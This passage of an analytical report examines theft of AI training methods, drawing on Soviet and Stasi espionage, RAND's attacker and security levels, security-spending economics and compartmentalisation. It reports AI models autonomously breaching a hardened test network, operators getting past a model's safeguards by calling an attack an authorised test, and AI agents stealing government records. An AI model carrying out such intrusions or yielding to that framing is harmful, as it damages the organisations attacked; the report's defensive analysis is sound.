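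AI developers face the same problem, as the *K2-Horizon* team found when its own mathematics training broke down on a smaller model. Leading Chinese developers are much better placed than Soviet factories were, because they already train models close to the frontier. Their engineers could probably fill many of the gaps in a stolen document, though this would take time not included in the example.

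### What a rival could learn without theft

The value of a stolen method depends on how long the thief would have gone without it. In the worked example, the rival steals a year's methods. If it would have learned the older half of them anyway, the theft is worth only a 1.7-fold gain, or a little over two months.

A rival can learn methods legally from publications. Aschenbrenner argued that this source was shrinking because leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. That is largely true of American companies, but several Chinese developers still release detailed technical reports. A rival can therefore start from the best published method, which may be well ahead of what it has invented itself.

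Independent discovery also limits the value of theft. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its training methods. Competitors could still see that a model could improve by reasoning at length before it answered, so they knew which direction to pursue. DeepSeek released R1, with a description of its methods, the following January. OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek used answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denies, so R1 may not be an entirely independent discovery. Either way, OpenAI's secret lasted only a few months after o1's release.

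Rivals can also hire the people who know the methods. Aschenbrenner suggested that a Chinese developer could offer a researcher $100 million, and such a person would bring practical skill that a document can't supply. Each move between American companies also adds to the number of places from which a method can leak.

Secrets that can be explained quickly can still survive in a competitive industry. Aschenbrenner gives the example of trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their edge even though an employee could give away much of it in an hour's conversation. But an AI company, unlike a trading firm, has to show customers what its methods can do, because it sells access to the result.

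### The Soviet atomic bomb

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working at Los Alamos, gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. On that estimate, espionage shortened the gap between the two countries' first tests by perhaps a third.

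Most of the remaining delay was industrial. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, and its first production reactor did not start until June 1948, three years after Fuchs handed over the design. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, later recalled that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, had told him that about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds seized in Germany had saved a year. The seized uranium may therefore have saved about half as much time as espionage did.

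Soviet physicists could also design a bomb themselves. They first built a copy of the American bomb because it was more certain to work. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter than the copy and nearly twice as powerful.

The case fits the third premise poorly, because the thief spent years building what it needed to use the design. It fits the fourth premise much better, but for a reason that may not apply to AI. A bomb does not have to be the best to deter an enemy, so a four-year-old design was enough to end the American monopoly. A four-year-old training method would be worth far less, because at the eight-month rate the leader would by then need only one sixty-fourth of the compute for the same performance.

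Aschenbrenner thinks AI will reach a similar threshold once models can do AI research. A country that stole such a model could use it to invent its own methods, even if it had been far behind. This argument is mainly about weights, however, and the country would still need compute to run the model and test its ideas.

### East German industry

East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the material its informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson matched 151,627 items from 1970 to 1989 to 16 sectors of the economy, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). They then tested whether the sectors that received more information caught up with their West German counterparts over the next three years in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital).

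*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that, without industrial espionage, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's summary puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The 2017 working paper estimated an effect less than half as large, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

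There is good evidence that the espionage caused the improvement. In the working paper, the economists looked at sectors that lost information when informants stopped reporting, perhaps often because they had retired or lost their jobs. The estimated benefit of the information was, if anything, larger. They also checked whether 18 other countries had gained on West Germany in the sectors the Stasi targeted, and found no such pattern.

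The programme was probably good value for money, but it did not bring East Germany close to the frontier. In 1989 West German productivity was still 189 per cent higher than East German productivity. In computers and electronics, the sector most like AI and the one the Stasi targeted most, the West German advantage grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have reached 562 per cent without espionage.

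The gains from Stasi espionage were largest in East German sectors already close to West Germany's level, and sectors furthest behind showed no clear effect. This suggests that a leading Chinese developer could gain much more from a stolen AI method than a country with no AI industry could. Most of the benefit came from a small share of the information. The Stasi rated only 2.8 per cent of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. That supports the second premise, because a thief who knows what to look for doesn't need to take much.

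Espionage also weakened the thief's own research. Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, called espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis goes further and judges the Stasi's technical espionage a failure, because the secrecy it required clashed with the openness that research needs.

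Chinese AI developers might avoid some of this damage. East German firms worked in a planned economy largely cut off from Western markets, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete with one another and publish their own research. A company that wants to beat its domestic rivals cannot rely on methods they might also obtain.

### How long the gain lasts

If the thief innovates more slowly than the leader after the theft, the gap widens again. Suppose the leader halves its compute needs every eight months and the rival, relying on its own research, does so every 16 months. The rival would lose the ground it gained from stealing a year's worth of the leader's methods in two years. A spy who remains in place would prevent this, which is why Dean measured theft in kilobytes per month instead of assuming a single theft.

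Theft might also slow the leader down. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) studied 164 publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies, 80 per cent of them for China's benefit. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years of a successful theft. Companies that thieves had targeted unsuccessfully showed no such fall, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the damage.

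This result should worry AI developers less than it first appears. Revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where an established technology can stay valuable for many years. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their methods quickly. The sample also contains only thefts that became public, and prosecutors may be more likely to pursue serious ones.

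American exports in the affected sectors fell by about 40 per cent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market grew as a result. They are less certain of their findings on exports than of those on companies.

### The forecasts against events

The 24-month period in Aschenbrenner's forecast ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows that a key American method had reached a Chinese developer through espionage by then, but thefts of methods are so easy to hide that the lack of evidence is a weak test of whether he was right. Some of his other expectations about security have not come true. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have replaced the strict security response Aschenbrenner expected.

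The performance of Chinese models is a more useful test. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute. By July 2026 the gap was small on some tasks and still wide on others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by British and American government institutes. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a harder test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did about 20 times.

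These tests covered only hacking, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Still, the results give no reason to think that Chinese developers have obtained everything the leading American companies know, or that they have been able to use it, but they are also hard to reconcile with a lead of several years. Theft could have helped Chinese developers stay this close, but so could distillation, publications, recruitment and their own research, and the scores do not show which of these did.

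## State budgets against company defences

If a stolen method can save a country's developers months of work, the government has good reason to spend heavily on getting it. Many security specialists doubt that a company can withstand such an effort alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities*, write that AI developers face state threats that no single company can address. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which tests AI developers' security and would gain business from some of the recommendations. Another four work at RAND, so the paper's agreement with RAND's own studies is not independent confirmation.

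### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND classifies attackers by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, a measure it calls operational capacity (OC). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classification in their study of insights.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing prepared | Hobbyist hackers |
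| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
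| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | Access developed over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a state's cheaper operations can fall into the lower classes. OC3 includes insiders because RAND judged that defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal gang. A disgruntled employee has much less money and skill than the gang, but already has access to the files.

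An OC4 operation has about 100 people working on one target for a year, including hackers, officers who recruit human sources, and people trained to enter buildings. A budget of $10 million is about $100,000 per person, which leaves little beyond wages, so the operation must rely on tools and infrastructure the intelligence service already has.

The leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, according to RAND. At full cost, 100 of them would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. Several governments could afford this. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, enough for 40 to 80 such operations. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. His figure came from a rival government and covers much more than spying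 on companies, but a tenth of it could staff 175 operations.

An OC5 operation involves about 1,000 people over several years and costs up to $1 billion. A company cannot fully test its defences against such a team, because some of the team's methods are unknown outside the intelligence service that runs it.

### What money does not buy

A criminal gang with $10 million would still be weaker than an intelligence service with the same budget. One reason is that the service's government will not prosecute its officers for breaking foreign laws on its orders, so they can fail and try again as long as they avoid countries that would arrest them. The United States gained custody of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted aerospace engineers, only after he travelled to Belgium, where police arrested him.

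States can also intercept communications by tapping cables or compelling telephone companies to cooperate. An intelligence service that knows who a researcher writes to and what about can forge a much more convincing message from a colleague.

States gained some of their access to computer systems years ago. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, which are hidden programs or devices that let an attacker return later. An implant placed in a telecommunications company for another purpose could help the same agency reach an AI developer that did not exist at the time.

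States reuse their attack preparations, so the market price of an attack overstates what one more operation costs them. A $2 million software flaw used on 40 targets costs $50,000 per target. Reuse is risky, though, because a victim that discovers the flaw may report it, and the software's maker can then fix it for everyone.

A developer has even less protection against theft by its own government. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure their models in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organisations.

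### The case that small developers cannot hold out

The pessimistic argument is that a state can outspend a small company and needs to find only one way in, while the company has to block every one. Strong security also has high fixed costs, which a small company must spread over few employees and little revenue. On this argument, small developers would stay exposed however carefully they spent their money.

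Closing every route is hard even for a careful company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes. If a company closed each one with 95 per cent reliability, and the routes failed independently, it would have only about a one-in-ten chance of closing them all. For a nine-in-ten chance, it would need to close each one with nearly 99.8 per cent reliability.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of fixed costs. A developer with 200 employees spends $10 million a year on security, the same as the cost of one OC4 operation. That is $50,000 per employee, a generous amount. In this example, each security specialist costs $400,000 a year.

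- Having two people watch the company's systems at all times takes about ten specialists, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays. They cost $4 million.
- Software, equipment and outside tests cost another $3 million.
- The remaining $3 million pays for seven people to handle updates, passwords, suppliers, offices, travel and staff screening.

A $4 million monitoring team costs a developer with 200 employees $20,000 per employee. The same team would cost a developer with 5,000 employees $800 per employee, though the larger developer would probably need a bigger team.

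The state has the advantage even when the two budgets are equal, because its 100 people have one target, while the company's 17 must guard against every attacker and do so again the next year.

### How much a company should spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-known model of this decision in 2002. A company has information that it would lose L dollars by losing, and the chance of a breach is v, so its expected loss is v × L. If it spends a further z dollars on security, the chance of a breach falls to S(z, v). The company's net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost:

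net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. The main assumptions in *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) are that each extra dollar helps less than the one before and that no amount of spending reduces the risk to zero. For two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best extra spending is never more than 1/e, or roughly 37 per cent, of the expected loss.

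A developer with a 30 per cent risk of losing $200 million has an expected loss of $60 million, so it should spend at most about $22 million more on security. The best amount may be far lower, depending on how much protection the money buys, which depends on the attacker.

Breaches can also harm people outside the company. Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to include these losses. If the theft in the example would also cost others $800 million, the total expected loss would be $300 million and the ceiling for the public would be about $110 million.

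The table compares the amount of extra spending that is best for the company with the amount that is best for the public. It uses a simple curve on which a certain sum halves the risk and twice that sum cuts it to a third. The percentages show the remaining risk.

| Cost of halving the risk | Best for the company | Best for the public |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $7 million (4%) | $16 million (2%) |
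| $20 million | $15 million (17%) | $57 million (8%) |
| $100 million | Nothing (30%) | $73 million (17%) |

The first row might describe amateur attackers, and the last a well-funded state. Against the state, the company's best financial choice is to spend nothing extra, because its first dollar would save it only 60 cents. That would leave in place a risk that the public would pay $73 million to reduce.

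The public's loss is much harder to estimate than the company's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say it is highly contested whether the spread of better AI methods is good or bad for society. If a stolen method mainly led to cheaper products, people elsewhere might gain from the theft, and the case for spending public money on protection would be weaker. If it helped an army or made a dangerous technology easier to use, the loss could far exceed $800 million.

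### Limits of the model

The 37 per cent ceiling can fail if security has large fixed costs, because the first dollars spent may achieve nothing, just as soundproofing three walls of a room does not stop an eavesdropper. If a $50 million programme would remove a $60 million expected loss and anything cheaper would be useless, the company should buy the programme, even though it costs 83 per cent of that loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that other researchers have found exceptions when the model's assumptions do not hold.

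The original model also treats the threat as fixed, but a spy looks at the target before deciding how much effort to make. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains. The paper finds that a defender should in some cases spend up to the full value of what it could lose, which would be $200 million in the example. It also finds that the spending level given by Gordon and Loeb's model is often too low.

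The model also assumes that a company knows the best use of any given sum, as *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) points out, but few companies do. It covers a single period and leaves out running costs, according to *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015), although salaries are a large part of a security budget. More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. For example, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts.

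For AI developers, the formula's inputs are a bigger problem than the formula itself. Many thefts of methods probably go unnoticed, so nobody can say whether a developer's yearly risk of theft is 3 per cent or 30 per cent, and the spending ceiling is ten times higher at 30 per cent. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why companies underspend than for setting a budget.

### Whether a state would target a small developer

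States have to ration their most expensive operations. RAND says even the most advanced states rarely carry out OC5 operations. One at full cost would use more than a quarter of the US Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations, though the spending would be spread over several years. It would also compete for staff with operations against foreign armies, governments and weapons programmes. A developer with 200 employees is unlikely to be the first target, especially if a larger company has the same methods and others as well.

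Rationing gives much less protection against OC4 operations. A state that can run 100 of them a year could aim one at each of ten AI developers and have 90 left for other targets.

Small developers may also have less worth taking. They have less compute for the experiments that show which ideas work, and many build on models that larger companies have released. Studies of companies in general find that hackers tend to prefer large ones, which offer higher returns and more ways in. But Britain's business secretary, Liz Kendall, warned in April 2026 that "attackers go where defences are weakest", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She was talking about criminals, who can take money from almost any company. A spy who wants a particular method can choose only among the companies that have it, but if one is small and badly protected, it is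 the obvious target.

A developer's headcount is a poor guide to what it knows. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had about 20 employees in early 2025, when investors valued it at around $30 billion. RAND found no strong link between an insight's size and its value, so a company like that could be worth stealing from even if it had little more than a few ideas.

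### Getting in and getting out

An attacker needs only one way in, but most operations then require several more steps, and the company can stop them by detecting any one. A thief with an even chance of going unnoticed at each of five steps would complete all five only about 3 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on monitoring, which is why monitoring takes so much of the hypothetical company's budget. The advantage is smaller for insights short enough to explain in conversation, because drawing one out of a researcher may take only a single step, which the company cannot monitor.

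Fixed costs are high mainly for defences against the most capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think defending against OC1 and OC2 attackers imposes little burden, and that an ordinary company can probably manage to defend against OC3. Protection against OC4 and OC5 would change how a developer works and might need government help.

Some protection is also cheaper for a small company. Only ten people in a 200-person company might know its best method, compared with about 1,000 at the leading American developer, according to Dean. A small company may need only one secure room and has fewer laptops to inspect. But dividing its secrets among staff will be harder, because each employee does several jobs.

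A company can rent much of its protection too. A cloud provider spreads the cost of guards, secure buildings and software updates over thousands of customers, and an outside monitoring service could replace most of the ten specialists in the hypothetical example. Gekker and colleagues also propose public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially, which would address the gap in the last row of the table.

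However, pooling protection creates a larger target. Intruders who obtained a single Microsoft key in 2023 could read email at 22 organisations. A supplier also cannot control what a developer's researchers say at conferences.

### What large budgets achieve

The largest companies can match some states' spending. In 2021 Microsoft pledged $20 billion for cybersecurity over five years. That is $4 billion a year, slightly more than the minimum RAND gives for American military spending on cyber operations in 2020. The figures are not strictly comparable, because much of Microsoft's money goes into products for its customers.

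Microsoft suffered two serious breaches in 2023 despite investing heavily in security. RAND also lists Google and several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that were badly breached despite such investment.

These cases suggest that even a rich developer cannot be sure of keeping a state out, and that a poor one has less chance still. But a second login check on that test account would probably have stopped the password attack, and any small developer can afford one. Large organisations also have thousands of forgotten accounts and old machines, so they spend part of their budget on a problem that small companies have less of.

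### Evidence on small developers

There is little public evidence about the security of small AI developers. The closest thing to a comparison is the TanStack attack of May 2026, in which Mistral appears to have lost more than the much larger OpenAI. This fits the pessimistic argument, but two victims of one criminal campaign are not enough to establish that size made the difference.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is another relatively small company that suffered a breach. OpenAI admitted that a combination of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems and reached the production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

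Evidence on British organisations in general also suggests that better-funded ones are safer. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, the 2026 review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, expects organisations with old technology and limited resources to fall behind and become more attractive targets. A recently founded AI company has limited resources but not old technology.

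The review also found that even state-linked intruders often used flaws the victim could already have fixed. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. States do not need advanced methods when simple ones work. Basic security will not stop a determined intelligence service, but it can force the service to use people and tools it would rather save for other targets.

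### AI and the cost of attack

All of these calculations assume that a skilled attack needs skilled people, which is becoming less true. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had gained access to them.

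On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder test called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, divided it into separate corporate, management and research sections, and did not deliberately include a route through it. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

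Each model started without login details on a machine connected to the network. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. AISI told the models only the goal.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
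| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The successful models formed hypotheses about the services they found, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

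Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, as was a Windows feature that protects stored login details, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network's machines had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

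In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh stressed that the test does not show that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as a minimum because a larger budget or human guidance could improve it.

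The $168 covers only running the model. A real attacker would also have to get past the safeguards, gain a first foothold, avoid detection and carry the stolen material away. Even so, five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than the $1,000 budget that RAND allows an OC1 amateur, for work that would previously have required a skilled team. Money and staff may therefore give states less of an advantage over other attackers. Their remaining advantages, such as legal cover, intercepted messages and old implants, do not come from money.

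AI can also help states, mainly by letting them attack more targets. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, cites a finding by the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after delegating reconnaissance and malware writing to DeepSeek and other open models. It also describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which up to eight AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records over four days. The agents' operators bypassed the model's safeguards by calling the attack an authorised test.

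Both accounts come from companies that sell security, and Taiwan's government did not say who was behind the July attack. Any other country's intelligence service could use such tools in the same way. If the tools let ten people do the work of 100, states will have less need to ration their operations, which would remove one of the best reasons to expect them to leave small developers alone.

AI has not yet replaced the most skilled attackers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category, Elite. The NCSC also found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Its review covers the year to August 2026, which ended before AISI's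 December results.

Safeguards will soon be less of an obstacle. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match the Zero Energy result during 2027. Whoever runs such a model can remove its restrictions. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in later tests, though it cautioned that they might not keep up with the most recent advances. A state that stole a leading model's weights could remove its restrictions without waiting for open-weight models to catch up.

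### AI and the cost of defence

Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage of knowing their own systems. In one project, a model found five steps that, combined, let an ordinary user of a cloud system reach other users' data. AISI says the search cost less than £150 in tokens and that a routine review would probably have missed the weakness. Two British pilot schemes have used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro.

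At these prices, the hypothetical 200-person developer could attack its own network every night for about $61,000 a year, or 0.6 per cent of its security budget. The developer would need a model without the usual safeguards, which OpenAI offers to some vetted defenders. For a small company, these nightly attacks could replace outside tests that it can afford only once or twice a year.

After finding a flaw, a company must still repair it without breaking anything, and Haigh advises organisations to do so within hours rather than days. A company with seven people for all such work could easily find more flaws than it can fix. AI can write many of the repairs, but somebody has to check them, and many flaws are in products that only a supplier can change.

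Formal verification could reduce the number of software flaws. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, such as never revealing a key, for every possible input. Such proofs used to take specialists years, but AI can now write many of them. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked verification as the ninth most important priority in AI security. However, a proof covers only the property that someone thought to specify, and it would not stop an employee with permission to read a secret from copying it.

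AI helps defenders least when spies target employees. It can flag unusual downloads, but it cannot stop a researcher from sharing a method from memory or reliably tell a friendly question at a conference from an attempt to steal information. If AI fixes most software flaws at leading developers, intelligence services will probably spend more of their budgets on recruiting insiders.

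## Security levels and what each would require

A developer has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it can choose its defences. RAND defines each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the matching class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, that a system at that level would probably stop. An SL3 system should stop the criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in OC3, but it can't be relied on to stop an intelligence service's standard operations, which belong to OC4.

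Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a weaker claim for the top level, SL5, than for the first four. They define the first four as systems that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, or most of them, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable states. An informed person could defend that claim, but nobody can be confident that it is true.

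For each level, the RAND team lists the minimum measures a system would need. The team compared experts' ratings of what each class of attacker can do with their ratings of what the defences can block, and adjusted levels that looked too weak or too strict. The lists summarise expert opinion, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using them as a compliance checklist. A level applies to a whole system. A company that builds shielded rooms but leaves passwords in its code has not reached SL4, because an attacker can bypass the rooms.

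### Levels for weights and levels for insights

RAND applies the scale separately to model weights (WSL1 to WSL5) and to algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5). Each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level and adds others, mostly covering people, documents and conversations.

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. This would also disrupt work less than protecting insights at ISL4, since few employees need to handle the weight files, whereas ISL4 restricts the devices, travel and conversations of everyone who knows a protected method. The reverse combination would make little sense, because ISL4 already includes the measures of WSL4.

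At WSL2 and above, developers store weights only on servers, which removes many ways to steal them. RAND's 2024 report could therefore examine the five settings in which weights exist: training, research, internal use, service to outside customers, and installation on a customer's own machines. The 2026 study has no such list for insights, which can be found wherever researchers work or talk.

### One training recipe at five levels

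Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with Dr Chen, the imaginary researcher who received her company's whole training recipe over Slack. At every level, she asks how the recipe's efficiency depends on the choice of data.

| Level | Who can read the whole recipe | What Dr Chen receives | Where staff may discuss or use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who can log in | The whole recipe | Anywhere, on the company's secured systems |
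| ISL2 | The training team and others with a clear need | A summary that answers her question | On approved, encrypted channels |
| ISL3 | Authorised members of the training compartment | A sanitised summary, through a monitored channel | On company devices, out of sight of outside windows |
| ISL4 | The same group, with two people needed to open the most sensitive parts | A sanitised summary with a hidden marker unique to her | In soundproofed rooms and on isolated networks |
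| ISL5 | Vetted staff who work in no other top compartment | A sanitised summary on a removable drive | Only inside the compartment's own secure building |

ISL1 consists of basic security measures. Employees must pass a second check at login, the company encrypts disks and messages, and software on laptops and servers looks for intruders. The company also keeps its experimental models off the public internet. Dr Chen can still read everything in the training team's repository. The company now records her access, but a thief who stole any employee's login could read the recipe too.

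ISL2 adds need-to-know sharing. The company grants access by role, removes it when people leave, and manages their phones and laptops centrally. It trains researchers to expect approaches from spies, and reviews any plan to train a public model on internal research documents, since the model might repeat them to customers. To learn about the recipe, Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary. A thief who broke into her account would find only the summary. This protection depends on managers' judgement, and a manager trying to help could still send too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues nevertheless consider ISL2 good value because many of its measures cost little.

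At ISL3 the company formally classifies documents and divides its research into compartments with meaningless codewords, such as ALPINE for the training recipe and SUMMIT for Dr Chen's work. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment and may not use their own devices or USB drives for research. An insider-threat programme includes screening of new employees, random checks of desks and devices, and software that learns each person's normal working patterns and flags unusual behaviour. Other controls target copying like Linwei Ding's at Google by limiting what can be copied from protected documents into unapproved applications and by monitoring uploads.

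Dr Chen no longer sees any ALPINE document. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. One such alert means little, but an employee who requested material from one compartment after another would leave a pattern that security staff could notice.

ISL4 is meant to limit the damage even if a state has placed an agent on the staff. Systems that run the most sensitive methods have no connection to the internet. Shielding and soundproofing keep radio signals and speech inside certain rooms, and there is no Wi-Fi. Staff leave their phones outside and may have their bags searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign travel, report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and take compulsory holidays so that a colleague can notice anything odd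 in their work. The company also distributes slightly altered versions of its secret documents so that it can trace a leaked copy to whoever received that version.

Two ALPINE employees now have to approve Dr Chen's request. Her computer's operating system tags every file she makes from the summary and stops her from exporting those files. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of SUMMIT's servers would get nothing from ALPINE except the summaries it had already sent.

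These rules depend on enforcement. A ban on outside devices would have covered the recorder that OpenAI staff reported finding in a conference room, but someone would still have had to notice a device the size of a thumb. Radio sensors might miss a recorder that stores sound on a memory card instead of transmitting it, so searches of people and rooms would matter more.

At ISL5, everyone with access to the most valuable methods holds a security clearance from one country's government or has passed an equivalent check. Nobody works on these methods remotely, and some staff may have to live on site. The compartments are in separate buildings and have different suppliers, so that one tampered delivery cannot expose them all.

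Dr Chen doesn't know who works in the ALPINE compartment, so she sends her question to administrators who are allowed to know that a request exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand over the drive at a designated point. To learn the whole company's methods, a state would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each building.

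### What compartments can and cannot do

Compartmentalisation divides information, people and systems so that no one person or breach can expose everything. Experts in the RAND study strongly agreed that it was the basis for protecting insights.

Compartments limit how much a spy can steal, but they don't make a theft less likely. Suppose a developer has 200 researchers and 0.5 per cent of them pass on secrets, the share Dean assumed in his forecast. If everyone can read everything, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one spy can read any given method. If the company splits its researchers into ten compartments of 20, that chance falls to about 10 per cent, but the chance that something leaks is still 63 per cent. The example also overstates the protection, because an intelligence service would aim its recruits at the most valuable compartment.

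A company has to decide where to draw the boundaries, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest several options, such as separating architecture designs from data processing, or current abilities from plans for future research. A company might also separate methods that improve AI generally from those that matter only for dangerous abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend tighter boundaries around techniques that work in many systems or will stay valuable for a long time.

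Sanitised summaries work best for large methods. Dr Chen can learn how the recipe responds to different data without learning its thousands of settings. But some findings are too short to summarise without giving them away. *K2-Horizon*, for example, reports that a specialist coding model improved when its training started from a mathematics model. A company can protect a finding like that only by restricting who hears it.

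The same finding shows why compartments are hard to maintain in research. Somebody had to know about both the mathematics model and the coding work to think of combining them. If the two teams had worked in separate ISL5 compartments, nobody might ever have had the idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule against working in two top compartments is particularly difficult for AI research, where people often combine ideas from several fields. They advise companies to organise projects so that few people need to cross a boundary, but a company cannot always know in advance which ideas will be useful together.

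Some people will still need a wider view. Executives who divide compute between projects have to know which ones are working, so a meeting of executives can bring together secrets that the company keeps separate elsewhere. An AI assistant that can search every repository creates a similar problem. ISL2 already requires companies to keep models trained on sensitive research inside the same security boundary as that research. At higher levels, this could mean a separate assistant for each compartment.

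### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, has the most detailed plan for reaching the top level, SL5. The task force wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Some preparations take years, so developers would have to begin long before that decision.

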